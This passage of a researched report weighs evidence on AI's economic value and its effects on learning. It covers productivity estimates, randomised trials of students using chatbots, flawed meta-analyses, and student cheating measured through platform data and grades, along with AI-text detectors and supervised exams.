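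Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, is more sceptical. Productivity can rise for a while because firms run their staff and machines harder, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure that removes this effect. Frey notes that this measure grew 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, compared with a headline figure of 1.8%. However, the 1.8% is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. Headline growth over the full year was 2.5% (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*), so comparing the same period widens the gap and strengthens Frey's point.

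Jason Furman, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, gives AI a little more credit. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026), he suggests that it may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019, which would be about a tenth of the 5%. In the same article, the economist Ilian Mihov sees no sign of AI in the figures and calculates that, after allowing for the amount of equipment, productivity had fallen in 2026. He was speaking in July, before the strong third quarter.

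These views are closer than they sound, ranging from roughly nothing to half a percent. National statistics are too imprecise to settle the matter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of growth for the year to the third quarter of 2026 from 2.1% to 2.4%, a change more than half the size of the effect Furman attributes to AI.

But half a percent of the American economy, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year, is about $150 billion, nearly as much as the $172 billion that users reported. A benefit of that size could easily go unnoticed in the national figures, so failing to see it there is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

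Sceptics often quote a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which needs the same conversion. He predicted that over ten years AI would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that more labour and equipment can't explain. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI makes cheaper by the average saving on that work. If AI made 5% of all work 14% cheaper, for instance, the total gain would be 0.7%.

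The result depends heavily on the inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made in the same year with the same formula, and theirs was much higher. Neither pair of inputs could reflect the coding agents that came later. (Acemoglu also calculated what happens if some of the new tasks are harmful, which belongs with the other attempts to subtract harm.)

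Acemoglu's forecast gain of 0.7% after ten years would be worth about $210 billion a year at the economy's present size. That is low for a technology that some people expect to transform the economy, but not compared with the other sums in this debate. Someone who accepted the forecast could still think that AI does far more good than harm.

### Research results

Some benefits appear neither in wages nor in surveys of users, because they reach people who may not know that AI played any part. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, October 2026, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In the same month OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Scott Aaronson (October 2026) explained in *The Mathocalypse* that it shows many standard methods for finding approximate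 solutions are about as good as any fast method can be, which could save programmers from looking for better ones. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) showed that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins, with some help from specialised biology models. About 11% of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests, according to UA.News (November 2026), and many medicines work by attaching to a protein. Anyone can use a published theorem for free, so most of its value goes to people other than those who produced it. If people would have found the same result twenty years later, the benefit is having it twenty years sooner. Nobody can yet sensibly estimate what these results are worth. They could be worth more than all the time saved on emails, or very little, and a protein that attaches to its target is still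 a long way from being a medicine.

### Which gains overlap with the user survey

Adding these gains to the $172 billion would count some of them twice. Suppose AI saves an office worker ten hours a month, each worth $30. She takes two hours as free time and spends the other eight on extra work worth $240 to her employer, who raises her pay by $20.

She would want $80 to give up AI: $60 for the free time and $20 for the raise. Her employer is $220 better off after paying for the raise, so the total gain is $300. Adding her $80 to the $240 of extra output would give $320, which counts the raise twice. Adding her $80 to the value of all ten hours would give $380, which also counts her free time twice.

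The amount to add to the survey total is therefore what employers and their customers gain after paying the workers. The Danish results suggest that raises have been small, so the overlap between the survey total and the value of extra output may be small too. Adding estimates from studies of time saved carries a greater risk of double counting, because they mix hours that the worker keeps with hours that go to the employer.

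Gains measured at individual companies can't be added to the national figures either. If American support agents resolve more problems an hour, or American developers ship better products, the national figures already include the gain to the extent that statisticians can measure it. But they include almost none of the benefit of personal use, such as planning a holiday or understanding a medical letter with a free chatbot, so survey estimates of its value can be added.

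If Furman's $150 billion is right, the two gains together come to roughly $240 billion to $320 billion a year, depending on how much they overlap. The higher figure assumes no overlap. The lower one excludes everything reported by the 48.6% of survey respondents who use AI for their jobs, which leaves about $88 billion of the survey total if they value it as much as other users do. This excludes too much, because the same people also use AI at home. On the other hand, extra output is not all profit, since firms have to pay for the computers and electricity that helped produce it.

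## Randomised trials of students learning with AI

Productivity studies measure what people produce with AI. A student's essay has almost no value as a product, because the teacher sets it so that the student learns by writing it. AI can therefore improve the essay and still leave the student worse off. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites research suggesting that people of college age send nearly half of all ChatGPT messages and that more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning.

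In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which students may use AI, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Using AI in these trials isn't cheating, because the researchers allow it. A useful trial must measure both how well students do a task with AI and how well they later do on a test without it.

Most researchers report the results in standard deviations, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58% of classmates.

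### Two trials with opposite results

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Turkey. One group practised maths with open access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Another used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints designed by teachers and held back the solutions. A third group had no AI.

Open access to the AI raised scores on the practice problems by 48%. But on an exam without AI, the same students scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it. Students who used the version with hints did not have this loss.

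Contractor and Reyes ran their trial in spring 2025 with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States, and got the opposite result. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Half the computer rooms allowed AI and provided a ChatGPT account. Students in the other rooms had Google, Wikipedia and the college library, which is realistically how they would study if generative AI did not exist. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, they came back for a ten-question test and another essay, again without help. The researchers hadn't told them to expect more tests.

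Students without AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gain was 3.9 points on an average of 50.0%, or 0.21 standard deviations. In percentages of the score without AI, the two trials compare as follows:

| | Turkish secondary students with open GPT-4 | American undergraduates with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | 48% higher (practice problems) | 8% higher (essay quality) |
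| Unaided test | 17% lower | 13% higher at once, 8% higher after a week |

The American gain is large by the standards of education trials. Contractor and Reyes compare it with the median effect of 0.10 standard deviations in a review of 747 trials of educational programmes, and with the average of 0.29 for human tutoring programmes. The American gain is an average over all students who were allowed AI, including about a third who never used the ChatGPT account. For students who used AI because they were allowed to, the estimated gain is 0.41 standard deviations immediately and 0.30 after a week.

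More students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules of the second test, but its result is less certain statistically, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time if AI made no difference. The second test is probably still the better guide, since it measures what students remembered.

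### What may explain the difference

Study time is one possible explanation. The undergraduates had little else to do in the computer room, and both groups worked for nearly all of the 35 minutes. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching for information. At home they could have stopped early, as students often seem to do on unsupervised homework. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes say their findings don't imply that widespread AI use will raise learning overall. But the Turkish students also practised in class, so study time probably explains less of the gap between the two trials than of the gap between the American trial and ordinary homework.

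The tasks also differed. A maths exam tests whether students can solve problems, and a student who gets solutions from a chatbot skips the practice that builds this skill. The undergraduates mainly needed to learn facts and mechanisms, and a chatbot can supply plenty of these when it explains gene editing. Even a student who has AI write the essay may learn something by reading it.

Age or ability could matter too. The undergraduates had an average SAT score of 1386 out of 1600, and more than 80% of students at their college already used AI. They also had a reason to learn the material, since each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery for $100 prizes. A student who cares only about the grade for an essay has more reason to let AI write it. Contractor and Reyes point out that before AI, even that student had to read and write to get the grade, and learned something by doing so.

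The best-supported explanation is the difference between tutoring and delegation. In Contractor and Reyes's model, students gain knowledge from both research and writing. Using AI as a tutor makes each minute of research more productive, while using it to write the essay removes the reward for the student's own work, so the student puts less effort into both research and writing. The net effect on learning depends on whether the gain in productivity outweighs the loss of effort.

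A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sorted them by type of use. Contractor and Reyes then compared each type with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations:

| How students used ChatGPT | Share of AI users | Essay written with AI | Unaided essay a week later | Unaided test at once | Unaided test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To work with them, mainly by explaining | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
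| Both | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
| To do the work for them | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

The students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best essays, and a week later they had no advantage left. This fits the model very well, but there were only about six of these students, 9% of AI users. They also chose how to use AI, and students who hand over the whole essay may be less interested in the topic to begin with.

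The Turkish trial doesn't have this problem, because the researchers decided who got hints and who got answers. Contractor and Reyes estimate that students given hints scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the unaided exam than students given answers. If students with hints did about as well as those without AI, the harm from open access in Turkey was similar in size to the benefit that lasted a week in America.

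Both trials used models that are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should make them better tutors, but they can also do more of a student's work on their own.

### Evidence from other trials

If delegation is the explanation, steering students away from it should help them learn. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that gave students the same AI tool and randomly varied how the researchers steered them to use it. In four, encouraging students to work with AI rather than hand the work over to it raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, a specially designed tutor did no better than ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste questions into the chatbot less but didn't raise their exam scores.

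A wider review by Stanford University's AI Hub for Education, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, covered 20 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect when it was published in March 2026. In November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated it to cover 52. The Hub's collection had grown to 1,686 papers by then, but only 32 of the 868 new ones met that standard. Five of the new studies of students took place in American schools, where the March review had found none. Most of the others involved university students.

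Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use improves learning consistently. In Brazil, for instance, AI sped up undergraduates' work on a presentation but lowered their scores on a surprise test of the concepts. American engineering students who spent three days studying machine learning with ChatGPT scored higher than those who used other resources. American high-school students also learned more from an interactive AI tool than from a digital textbook, so age alone can't explain why the Turkish and American trials disagree.

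Several other trials found no benefit from AI tutors or hints compared with ordinary materials or practice websites. In one American trial, researchers added an AI tutor to a maths website for pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. The tutor produced a significant gain on the practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, and pupils showed no clear overall gain on a later test. The rule may have mattered because it kept pupils from moving on without thinking.

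Withholding answers does not always help students learn. The March review judged tools that reason through a problem step by step more promising than general chatbots, which fits the Turkish result. But in a newer trial of 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. Among German pupils in grades 7 to 9, extra prompts about motivation and study strategies did not affect how much they learned. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the help may matter more than whether the tool withholds answers. This seems plausible, since teachers wrote the Turkish hints and AI wrote those in the college trial, but no trial has varied quality and withholding separately.

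In three of the trials that Walker and colleagues reviewed, students who used AI liked the experience better or found the work less demanding but did no better on the tests. Students can also misjudge how much AI helps. The Middlebury students who had studied without it guessed that it would have raised their own scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, over six times the measured gain of 3.9. Those who had been allowed AI came closer, guessing 3.0 points.

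If AI stops students learning something and they don't notice, the survey of what AI is worth to its users doesn't count that loss. The Middlebury result is mildly reassuring, since the students who had just used AI judged its effect accurately. But they were asked soon after a test, and most users aren't.

None of the 52 papers establishes whether AI affects learning in the long term. Among American students, the longest follow-ups of learning gains took place about a week later. A clear gain after a week may have little bearing on what a student can do in a job three years later. Many of the trials are also small, and some of the programming studies had 20, 22 or 24 participants.

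### Why 39 positive meta-analyses don't settle it

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, which should make it more reliable than any single study. According to *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026), all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education report a substantial benefit. Taken at face value, they would easily outweigh the Turkish trial.

Patrick O'Neill, a professor at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, audited 14 of them in 2026 and found serious faults in all of them. Some contained impossible statistics or cited references that did not exist. Many of the underlying studies did not measure what AI adds to learning. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions at all, but the extra teaching could explain the whole difference. Another study counted as evidence of a benefit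 because students felt less anxious after chatting with a bot.

In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a blog post republished by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, Ben Williamson quotes O'Neill's conclusion that none of the 14 offered "a valid basis for the claims they advanced". Williamson also describes a separate check of two meta-analyses of ChatGPT, in which Alyssa Lawson and colleagues found that most of the underlying studies had not given the group without ChatGPT comparable teaching.

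O'Neill's other main concern is publication bias, which arises when positive results are more likely to get published. Two thirds of the calls for papers that O'Neill examined specifically asked for research on AI's benefits. Suppose an AI tool has no effect and many researchers test it, each with two groups of 22 students. In trials that small, chance typically moves the result up or down by about 0.3 standard deviations. If journals publish only the positive results, the published average will be about 0.24 standard deviations, and a researcher who combines these papers correctly will still conclude that the tool works.

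A Springer Nature journal has retracted one of the meta-analyses, Wang and Fan (2025), almost a year after publishing it. The paper had reported that ChatGPT improved learning by 0.867 standard deviations, about three times the average effect of human tutoring. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* describes numerous errors in the figures the paper took from other studies. The publisher said that Wang and Fan never replied to its messages, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). By the time of the retraction, other researchers had cited the paper hundreds of times.

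O'Neill is working on a new meta-analysis. In preliminary results from 44 well-designed experiments, the effects ranged from very helpful to very harmful and averaged roughly zero, according to Power Orlando's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026), a reprint of Barshay's article.

Two other analyses give somewhat higher averages. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, pooled 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses, using a broader search than the one behind the count of 39. Adjusting for publication bias cut the average to 0.196 standard deviations, about a third of the unadjusted figure, with a plausible range from zero to 0.323. Contractor and Reyes got a similar average, 0.19, from 14 trials that gave students AI while they learned and then tested them without it.

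Results in mathematics look better. The third version of *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold, 2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in the subject, found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations across 24 studies, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.67. The average was 0.31 when the analysis covered 15 studies. Covering only one subject makes the studies easier to compare, but the average could still be too high if disappointing trials are less likely to be published.

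The average benefit seems more likely to be modest than large, and it could still be zero. But a school can't learn much from any single average about which tool to choose. In the analysis by Bartoš and colleagues, the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.5 to +1.9 standard deviations. Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, compares combining all uses of AI in education to asking whether maths teaching works, when that depends on how someone teaches it. Susanna Loeb, who co-wrote the Stanford reviews, thinks it is too early for a meta-analysis to be useful to schools.

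These averages are also a poor guide to AI's net benefit because they depend on how many trials test each use of AI, whereas net benefit depends on how many students use it each way. Suppose tutoring raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations and delegation lowers them by 0.2. If researchers run three trials of tutoring for every one of delegation, all the same size, the average is a gain of 0.1. If three students delegate for every one who uses AI as a tutor, the average student loses 0.1. Only the second average describes AI's effect on students, and calculating it requires knowing how they use AI outside trials. A school needs the same information before it decides whether to ban AI.

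### Benefits to teachers

AI can help teachers even if their students learn no more than before. Walker and colleagues reviewed 12 papers on tools for educators, including a trial in England in which teachers used AI mainly to write questions and quizzes. Using AI cut the time they spent preparing lessons, and the researchers detected no decline in the quality of the lesson plans.

AI also seems to help with feedback. At one American university, teaching assistants who received AI suggestions gave students better feedback, and nearly twice as much of it, in the same time. Students improved their assignments more as a result, although they did not do significantly better on a later test. In German secondary schools, AI feedback on writing led to about the same results as feedback from teachers. This is good news because a teacher with thirty essays to mark would otherwise spend hours writing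 comments.

Students who do more work don't always learn more. When American teachers received AI summaries of how their classes were doing on assignments, students became more likely to start and finish the work, but average scores did not improve.

The clearest warning comes from another trial in Turkey, where researchers gave secondary-school teachers a general AI tool to support their teaching. The teachers mostly used it to produce classroom materials, which they accepted with few changes. Their students became less motivated and less confident, though nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores did not change overall, but they fell among students whose teachers' classes had been performing below the median. The researchers think the teachers may have been delegating to AI much as students do.

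By contrast, an American trial gave tutors AI suggestions during live sessions, and students of the less experienced and lower-rated tutors benefited most. Novices also gained most among the customer-support agents. Weaker teachers may be able to use a good suggestion about the next step even if they can't spot what is wrong with a whole worksheet. This is only a guess, because the two trials differed in many other ways.

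The $172 billion estimate includes part of the value of teachers' saved time, but not the effect on their students. The few trials that measured this effect have found benefits in some uses of AI and harm in others.

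## Cheating on unsupervised coursework and exams

The students in these trials had permission to use AI. Many other students don't have permission, and they do most of their coursework unsupervised. A student who hands in a chatbot's work as her own may learn less than if she had done it herself, and employers and universities may learn less about her from the grade.

Lost learning and misleading grades can occur separately. A student who copies her homework and then fails a supervised exam has missed out on learning, but her grade is accurate. A student who studies hard for a take-home exam and then lets a chatbot improve her answers has learned the material, but her grade is higher than her own work would have earned. Not learning mostly harms the student herself, while a misleading grade harms employers and honest classmates.

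### How many students cheat with AI

Surveys of American high-school students suggest that ChatGPT changed cheating very little. In autumn 2023, about 60% to 70% of students reported some kind of cheating, the same as before ChatGPT, according to Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024). Denise Pope, the Stanford researcher who ran the surveys, had expected a rise. A later survey of 4,354 students at six schools, taken a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, also found no change in the pattern of cheating, according to Challenge Success' *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026).

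Pope and her colleague Victor Lee told the Stanford Graduate School of Education that students in the surveys answer questions about specific acts, such as copying material word for word in the past month, rather than about whether they cheat. Pope thinks that the anonymous answers are fairly honest but that students may understate how often they do these things.

Questions like these measure how many students cheat, not how many assignments they cheat on. A student who copied one worksheet a month in 2022 and now has a chatbot do all of them gives the same answer both times.

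Some researchers use methods that hide each person's answer. In a list experiment, for example, half of the students see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus "I have used AI to cheat". Each student reports only how many are true of them. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% have cheated. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that tried to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers. These found that 20% to 34% of college students had used AI to cheat, but not how often they did it.

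In an earlier study, Rismanchian and colleagues looked for signs of AI use in the work of 70 undergraduates. About 20% relied heavily on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course, and more than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied it. Some of those denials may have been true, but they are a good reason to be cautious about surveys that ask students whether they used AI.

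Asking students about each other gives a higher figure. Nearly 60% of American teenagers told the Pew Research Center that students at their school use chatbots to cheat very or somewhat often (Small, 2026, *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now ‘Normal’*). This is weak evidence of how many students cheat, because a whole school can know about the same few people. In the same survey, 10% said they relied on chatbots for most or all of their schoolwork.

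Many of these students would have cheated without AI. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) describes a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. Requests to Chegg, a homework-help website, nearly tripled in five science and technology subjects between mid-2019 and mid-2020. The share of students who cheat only because of AI is therefore probably lower than 20% to 34%, though the amount of cheating could have risen by more than that if students who would have cheated anyway now do it more often.

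### Study time on ALEKS

Records of how students work don't depend on students admitting to cheating. The best ones come from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million of its learning records from between 2015 and 2025, covering students from Grade 5 (ages 10 to 11) to college.

They compared two kinds of problem. A word problem consists entirely of text, so a student can paste it into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem requires the student to read a plot and move things around on the screen, which was much harder to hand over to a chatbot. Without AI, the time that students spend on the two kinds should follow similar trends. The researchers estimated the difference with this equation:

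*Average log time = topic effect + quarter effect + β × word problem × quarters since ChatGPT*

The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer than others. The quarter effect removes anything that changed for all problems at once, such as a weaker group of students. *β* is then the extra change in time spent on word problems in each quarter after ChatGPT's release. For college students it was −0.0284, a fall of 2.8% a quarter, which compounds to 26.9% over eleven quarters.

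| Students | Change in time on word problems after eleven quarters, relative to graph problems |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% (could easily be chance) |
| Middle school | −9.0% |
| High school | −31.3% |
| College | −26.9% |

Time on graph problems stayed stable. Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower on word problems relative to graph problems, so the fall in time on word problems reversed an existing trend.

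The averages don't show how many students were copying, but the equation gives a rough estimate. If copying cuts the time on a problem by 80%, college students would have to copy about 19% of word problems to produce the fall in their group. If copying only halves the time, they would have to copy about 45%. Some of this wasn't cheating, because ALEKS problems are often practice, and teachers may allow AI for them.

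Students might instead have become faster at word problems because they were learning better. To check this, Rismanchian and colleagues used 12.2 million response times from an ALEKS placement test, which more than 400 American colleges use to decide where new students start in mathematics. Some students take it at a test centre with a supervisor and others take it alone. A second set of placement tests recorded whether answers were correct. The table shows the changes for word problems relative to graph problems over eleven quarters:

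| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer | No change | −11.6% |
| Odds of a correct answer | −25% | +85% |

Students got faster at word problems only when unsupervised, which is very strong evidence that they were using AI. If they had become faster in general, they would also have been faster under supervision. This comparison uses test results from a different set of students, so it doesn't directly check the 26.9% fall in study time.

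### Whether ALEKS users learned less

The evidence on learning is weaker. The placement test normally picks each question based on the student's earlier answers, which makes results hard to compare over time. Rismanchian and colleagues therefore used only the roughly one in 30 questions that the test had assigned at random, which left 6,698 supervised answers.

A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer means a smaller percentage fall in the share of correct answers. If students used to get 60% of word problems right, the odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Cutting them by a quarter gives 1.125, or 53% right. The margin of error is wide, with a 95% interval for the odds ratio (the later odds divided by the earlier odds) of 0.56 to 0.98. In this example, the new score could be anywhere from 46% to just under 60%.

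The result also depends on how the effect is assumed to change over time. In the main model, it grows steadily after ChatGPT's release. A simpler before-and-after model gives an odds ratio of 0.82, with a standard error that implies a confidence interval just including no change. The steady-growth model seems more realistic because students took time to adopt AI, but a result that depends on this choice is not very secure.

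Rismanchian and colleagues rely heavily on the contrast between supervised and unsupervised scores, arguing that a new curriculum or weaker students would have moved both in the same direction. This is persuasive against any single alternative cause, but two causes together could produce the same pattern. For example, if students' reading had deteriorated since the pandemic, they would do worse on supervised word problems, while copying from AI would raise their unsupervised scores. The data on correct answers begin in mid-2020, so they include no pre-pandemic period for comparison.

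The data also can't connect a particular student's AI use to her later mistakes. Four of the five co-authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth interned there. I doubt these ties biased the result much, because a finding that students copy their way through ALEKS is bad publicity for the company, but an independent replication would help.

### Homework in a Chinese county

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) found a much larger loss in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, which followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China for up to 30 months. Students reported when they had first used generative AI, and the county supplied their homework and exam records. The researchers used difference-in-differences, with students who never used AI as the comparison group.

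After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college also fell, by 24% and 18%, though the full drop took about two years to appear. If that is right, trials that last a week or a term miss much of the harm.

About 81% of the AI users appeared to have AI do their homework for them. They finished much faster than even the fastest students without AI, and their homework scores were about what a chatbot would get. AI users who spent as much time on homework as non-users got similar exam scores. This is consistent with the difference in the randomised trials between using AI as a tutor and delegating the work to it.

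The size of the loss is hard to accept at face value. It equals 1.4 standard deviations of students' average scores, enough to move someone from the middle of the class to behind about 92% of classmates. Within a single subject, where scores are more spread out, it is about half as many standard deviations. Students also chose when to start using AI. Losing interest in school could lead a teenager both to copy homework and to do worse in exams, and the comparison would count the whole drop as an effect of AI. By the end, only about a fifth of students had never used AI, and they may have been unusually diligent. The study is good evidence that many students outsource homework, but weaker evidence of how much it lowers their scores.

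### Whether grades have risen

If copied work earns better marks, grades should have risen most in courses that rely on unsupervised work. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, found this pattern in more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a public university in Texas. In courses with more writing and coding, A grades became about 30% more common once students had ChatGPT, an increase of 13 percentage points. According to The Decoder's *AI is inflating student grades*, work that would have earned an A-minus or a B-plus now gets an A.

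Chirikov found larger grade increases in courses where homework carried more weight, and none in courses with more oral presentations. If better learning explained the increases, they should appear in exams as well as homework. Both results suggest that students' submitted work improved more than their learning did.

Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, found much less. They studied 138,386 students at a public university in the American Midwest between 2016 and 2025. From course outlines, they calculated how much of each course's grade came from unsupervised work that students could do with AI. They used the 2019 outlines so that later changes by teachers wouldn't affect the measure.

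The pandemic makes the result uncertain. Between 2020 and 2022, grades in the more exposed courses fell by about 0.06 points relative to other courses, on a scale from 0 to 4. If that dip had worn off by 2023, AI raised grades by only 0.01 points. If the dip would have continued without AI, then AI offset it and raised grades by 0.07 points. The data rule out an increase above 0.11 points, which is less than half the difference between a B-minus and a B.

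Zumel Dumlao and colleagues also describe a study of about 36,000 students at an Israeli university by Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd. The average effects compare as follows:

| University | Courses compared | Rise in average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Only writing and coding tasks against none | 0.12 out of 4 |
| Midwest | Entirely unsupervised work against none | 0.01 to 0.07 out of 4 |
| Israel | Mostly take-home work against mostly exams | 0.6 to 1.3 out of 100 |

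All three effects are small, and the Israeli one disappears in the strictest comparisons. The Midwestern study may understate the problem because it has no course outlines from computer science or business, and chatbots are especially good at code. Teachers may also have marked more strictly as submitted work improved, which would keep average grades down without preventing any cheating.

### Whether grades still identify the able students

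A grade's value to an employer depends on who gets it, so a small change in the average grade can hide a larger loss of information. Chirikov's figures imply that the share of A grades rose from about 43% to 56%. If everyone who would have got an A still gets one, nearly a quarter of A grades now go to students who would have got a lower grade.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues tested this more directly, using students' scores on the SAT and ACT, the American college admission tests. Before the pandemic, an extra 100 SAT points predicted a grade 0.21 points higher within the same course. If weak students were getting top grades by copying, that link should have weakened most in courses with more unsupervised work. They detected no such pattern, and the data rule out a weakening of more than about a sixth. This is reassuring, although an admission test taken years earlier is a poor measure of what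 someone learned in a particular course.

In some courses the grade may now be nearly useless as a measure of what students know. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave a closed-book, take-home midterm on the honour system. The 86 students averaged 96 out of 100. Many proved one result with the same convoluted argument, which ChatGPT also produced when Serrano gave it the question. He then announced a supervised final, and 27 students dropped the course or missed the exam. The 59 who took it averaged 48.8, after averaging 95.7 on the midterm.

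Students who did well on the midterm should have tended to do better than their classmates on the final, even though a harder exam or nerves could lower everyone's score. Topaz and Bahl found a correlation of just 0.06 between midterm and final scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was roughly 0.4 to 0.7 in simulated classes without cheating, and nearly 0.6 in two earlier bodies of research on supervised and unsupervised tests.

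Topaz and Bahl conclude that midterm scores may not have predicted final scores at all. Copying would explain this, but so would a final that tested very different skills, and the scores can't be used to identify who cheated. The class is also a poor guide to other classes. It usually had about 30 students and filled up after Serrano announced the take-home exam, so it may have attracted people who planned to cheat.

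*Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (Brattli, Utne and Lynch, 2026) covers 1,066 students who took a compulsory course on organisations and leadership at a Norwegian university. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and could use any source. In 2025 the university replaced it with a supervised exam without notes or internet. The failure rate had been between about 3% and 6%, and it rose to 18.4%, while the share of top grades hardly changed.

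Brattli and colleagues think that AI had been helping weak students to pass. They also caution that students taking the new exam had no notes and faced more time pressure and anxiety, and that they had no record of who used AI. But few students failed the take-home exam even in 2021 and most of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. To isolate the effect of AI, one would need to know how many would have failed a supervised exam in 2021. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2020 study in which average scores in two online courses were 13.5 and 18.6 percentage points lower with webcam supervision than without it. A good part of the Norwegian increase in failures might therefore have happened without AI.

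### Detectors and false accusations

Teachers can't reliably recognise AI-written work by reading it. Northeastern University's *Assessment in an AI-Ubiquitous World* cites research in which experienced graders failed to distinguish it from students' own work. In *The Integrity of Psychology Assessments in the AI Age*, 36 of 40 AI-written assessments were good enough to pass.

Detection software has improved. In a 2023 test of fourteen detectors described by Topaz and Bahl, overall accuracy was below 80%, and the detectors missed about half of the AI passages that had been edited or paraphrased. In a 2026 test of four detectors on 160 documents, false alarms were rare, and one detector worked well even on disguised text. The researchers still advised against using a detector as the only evidence in a serious case.

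Even rare false alarms add up over many essays. Suppose AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 160 AI essays and 16 written by students, so one accused student in eleven is innocent. If errors are random, an honest student who submits forty essays during a degree has a 55% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

AI detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. A 2023 study ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61.3% of them as AI-generated. They made almost no mistakes on essays by American thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds. Newer detectors may be fairer, but a university that relies on detectors to catch cheating risks falsely accusing its foreign students.

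Many universities seem to have reached a similar view. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 55 policy documents from universities, publishers and other bodies, nearly half of them British. Of the 23 that took a position on detectors, 16 rejected them and only one required them. Asking students to declare their AI use doesn't work well either. At one British business school, 74% of students left the compulsory declaration blank.

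### The price of supervision

Supervised exams deal with the problem more directly. Topaz and Bahl report that Princeton scheduled 49 take-home final exams in spring 2026, down from 168 in spring 2025.

The direct cost of watching students is modest. If an invigilator earns $25 an hour and watches 30 students for three hours, the cost is $2.50 per student, or $20 a year for eight exams. Rooms and separate arrangements for disabled students add to this. The larger drawback is probably educational. A three-hour exam can't test whether someone can research a question for a month, and Ansari notes that it can disadvantage students who perform badly under time pressure. If a university moves all its marks to exams, students might also stop doing the coursework, although they have more reason to learn the material themselves if they expect a supervised exam.

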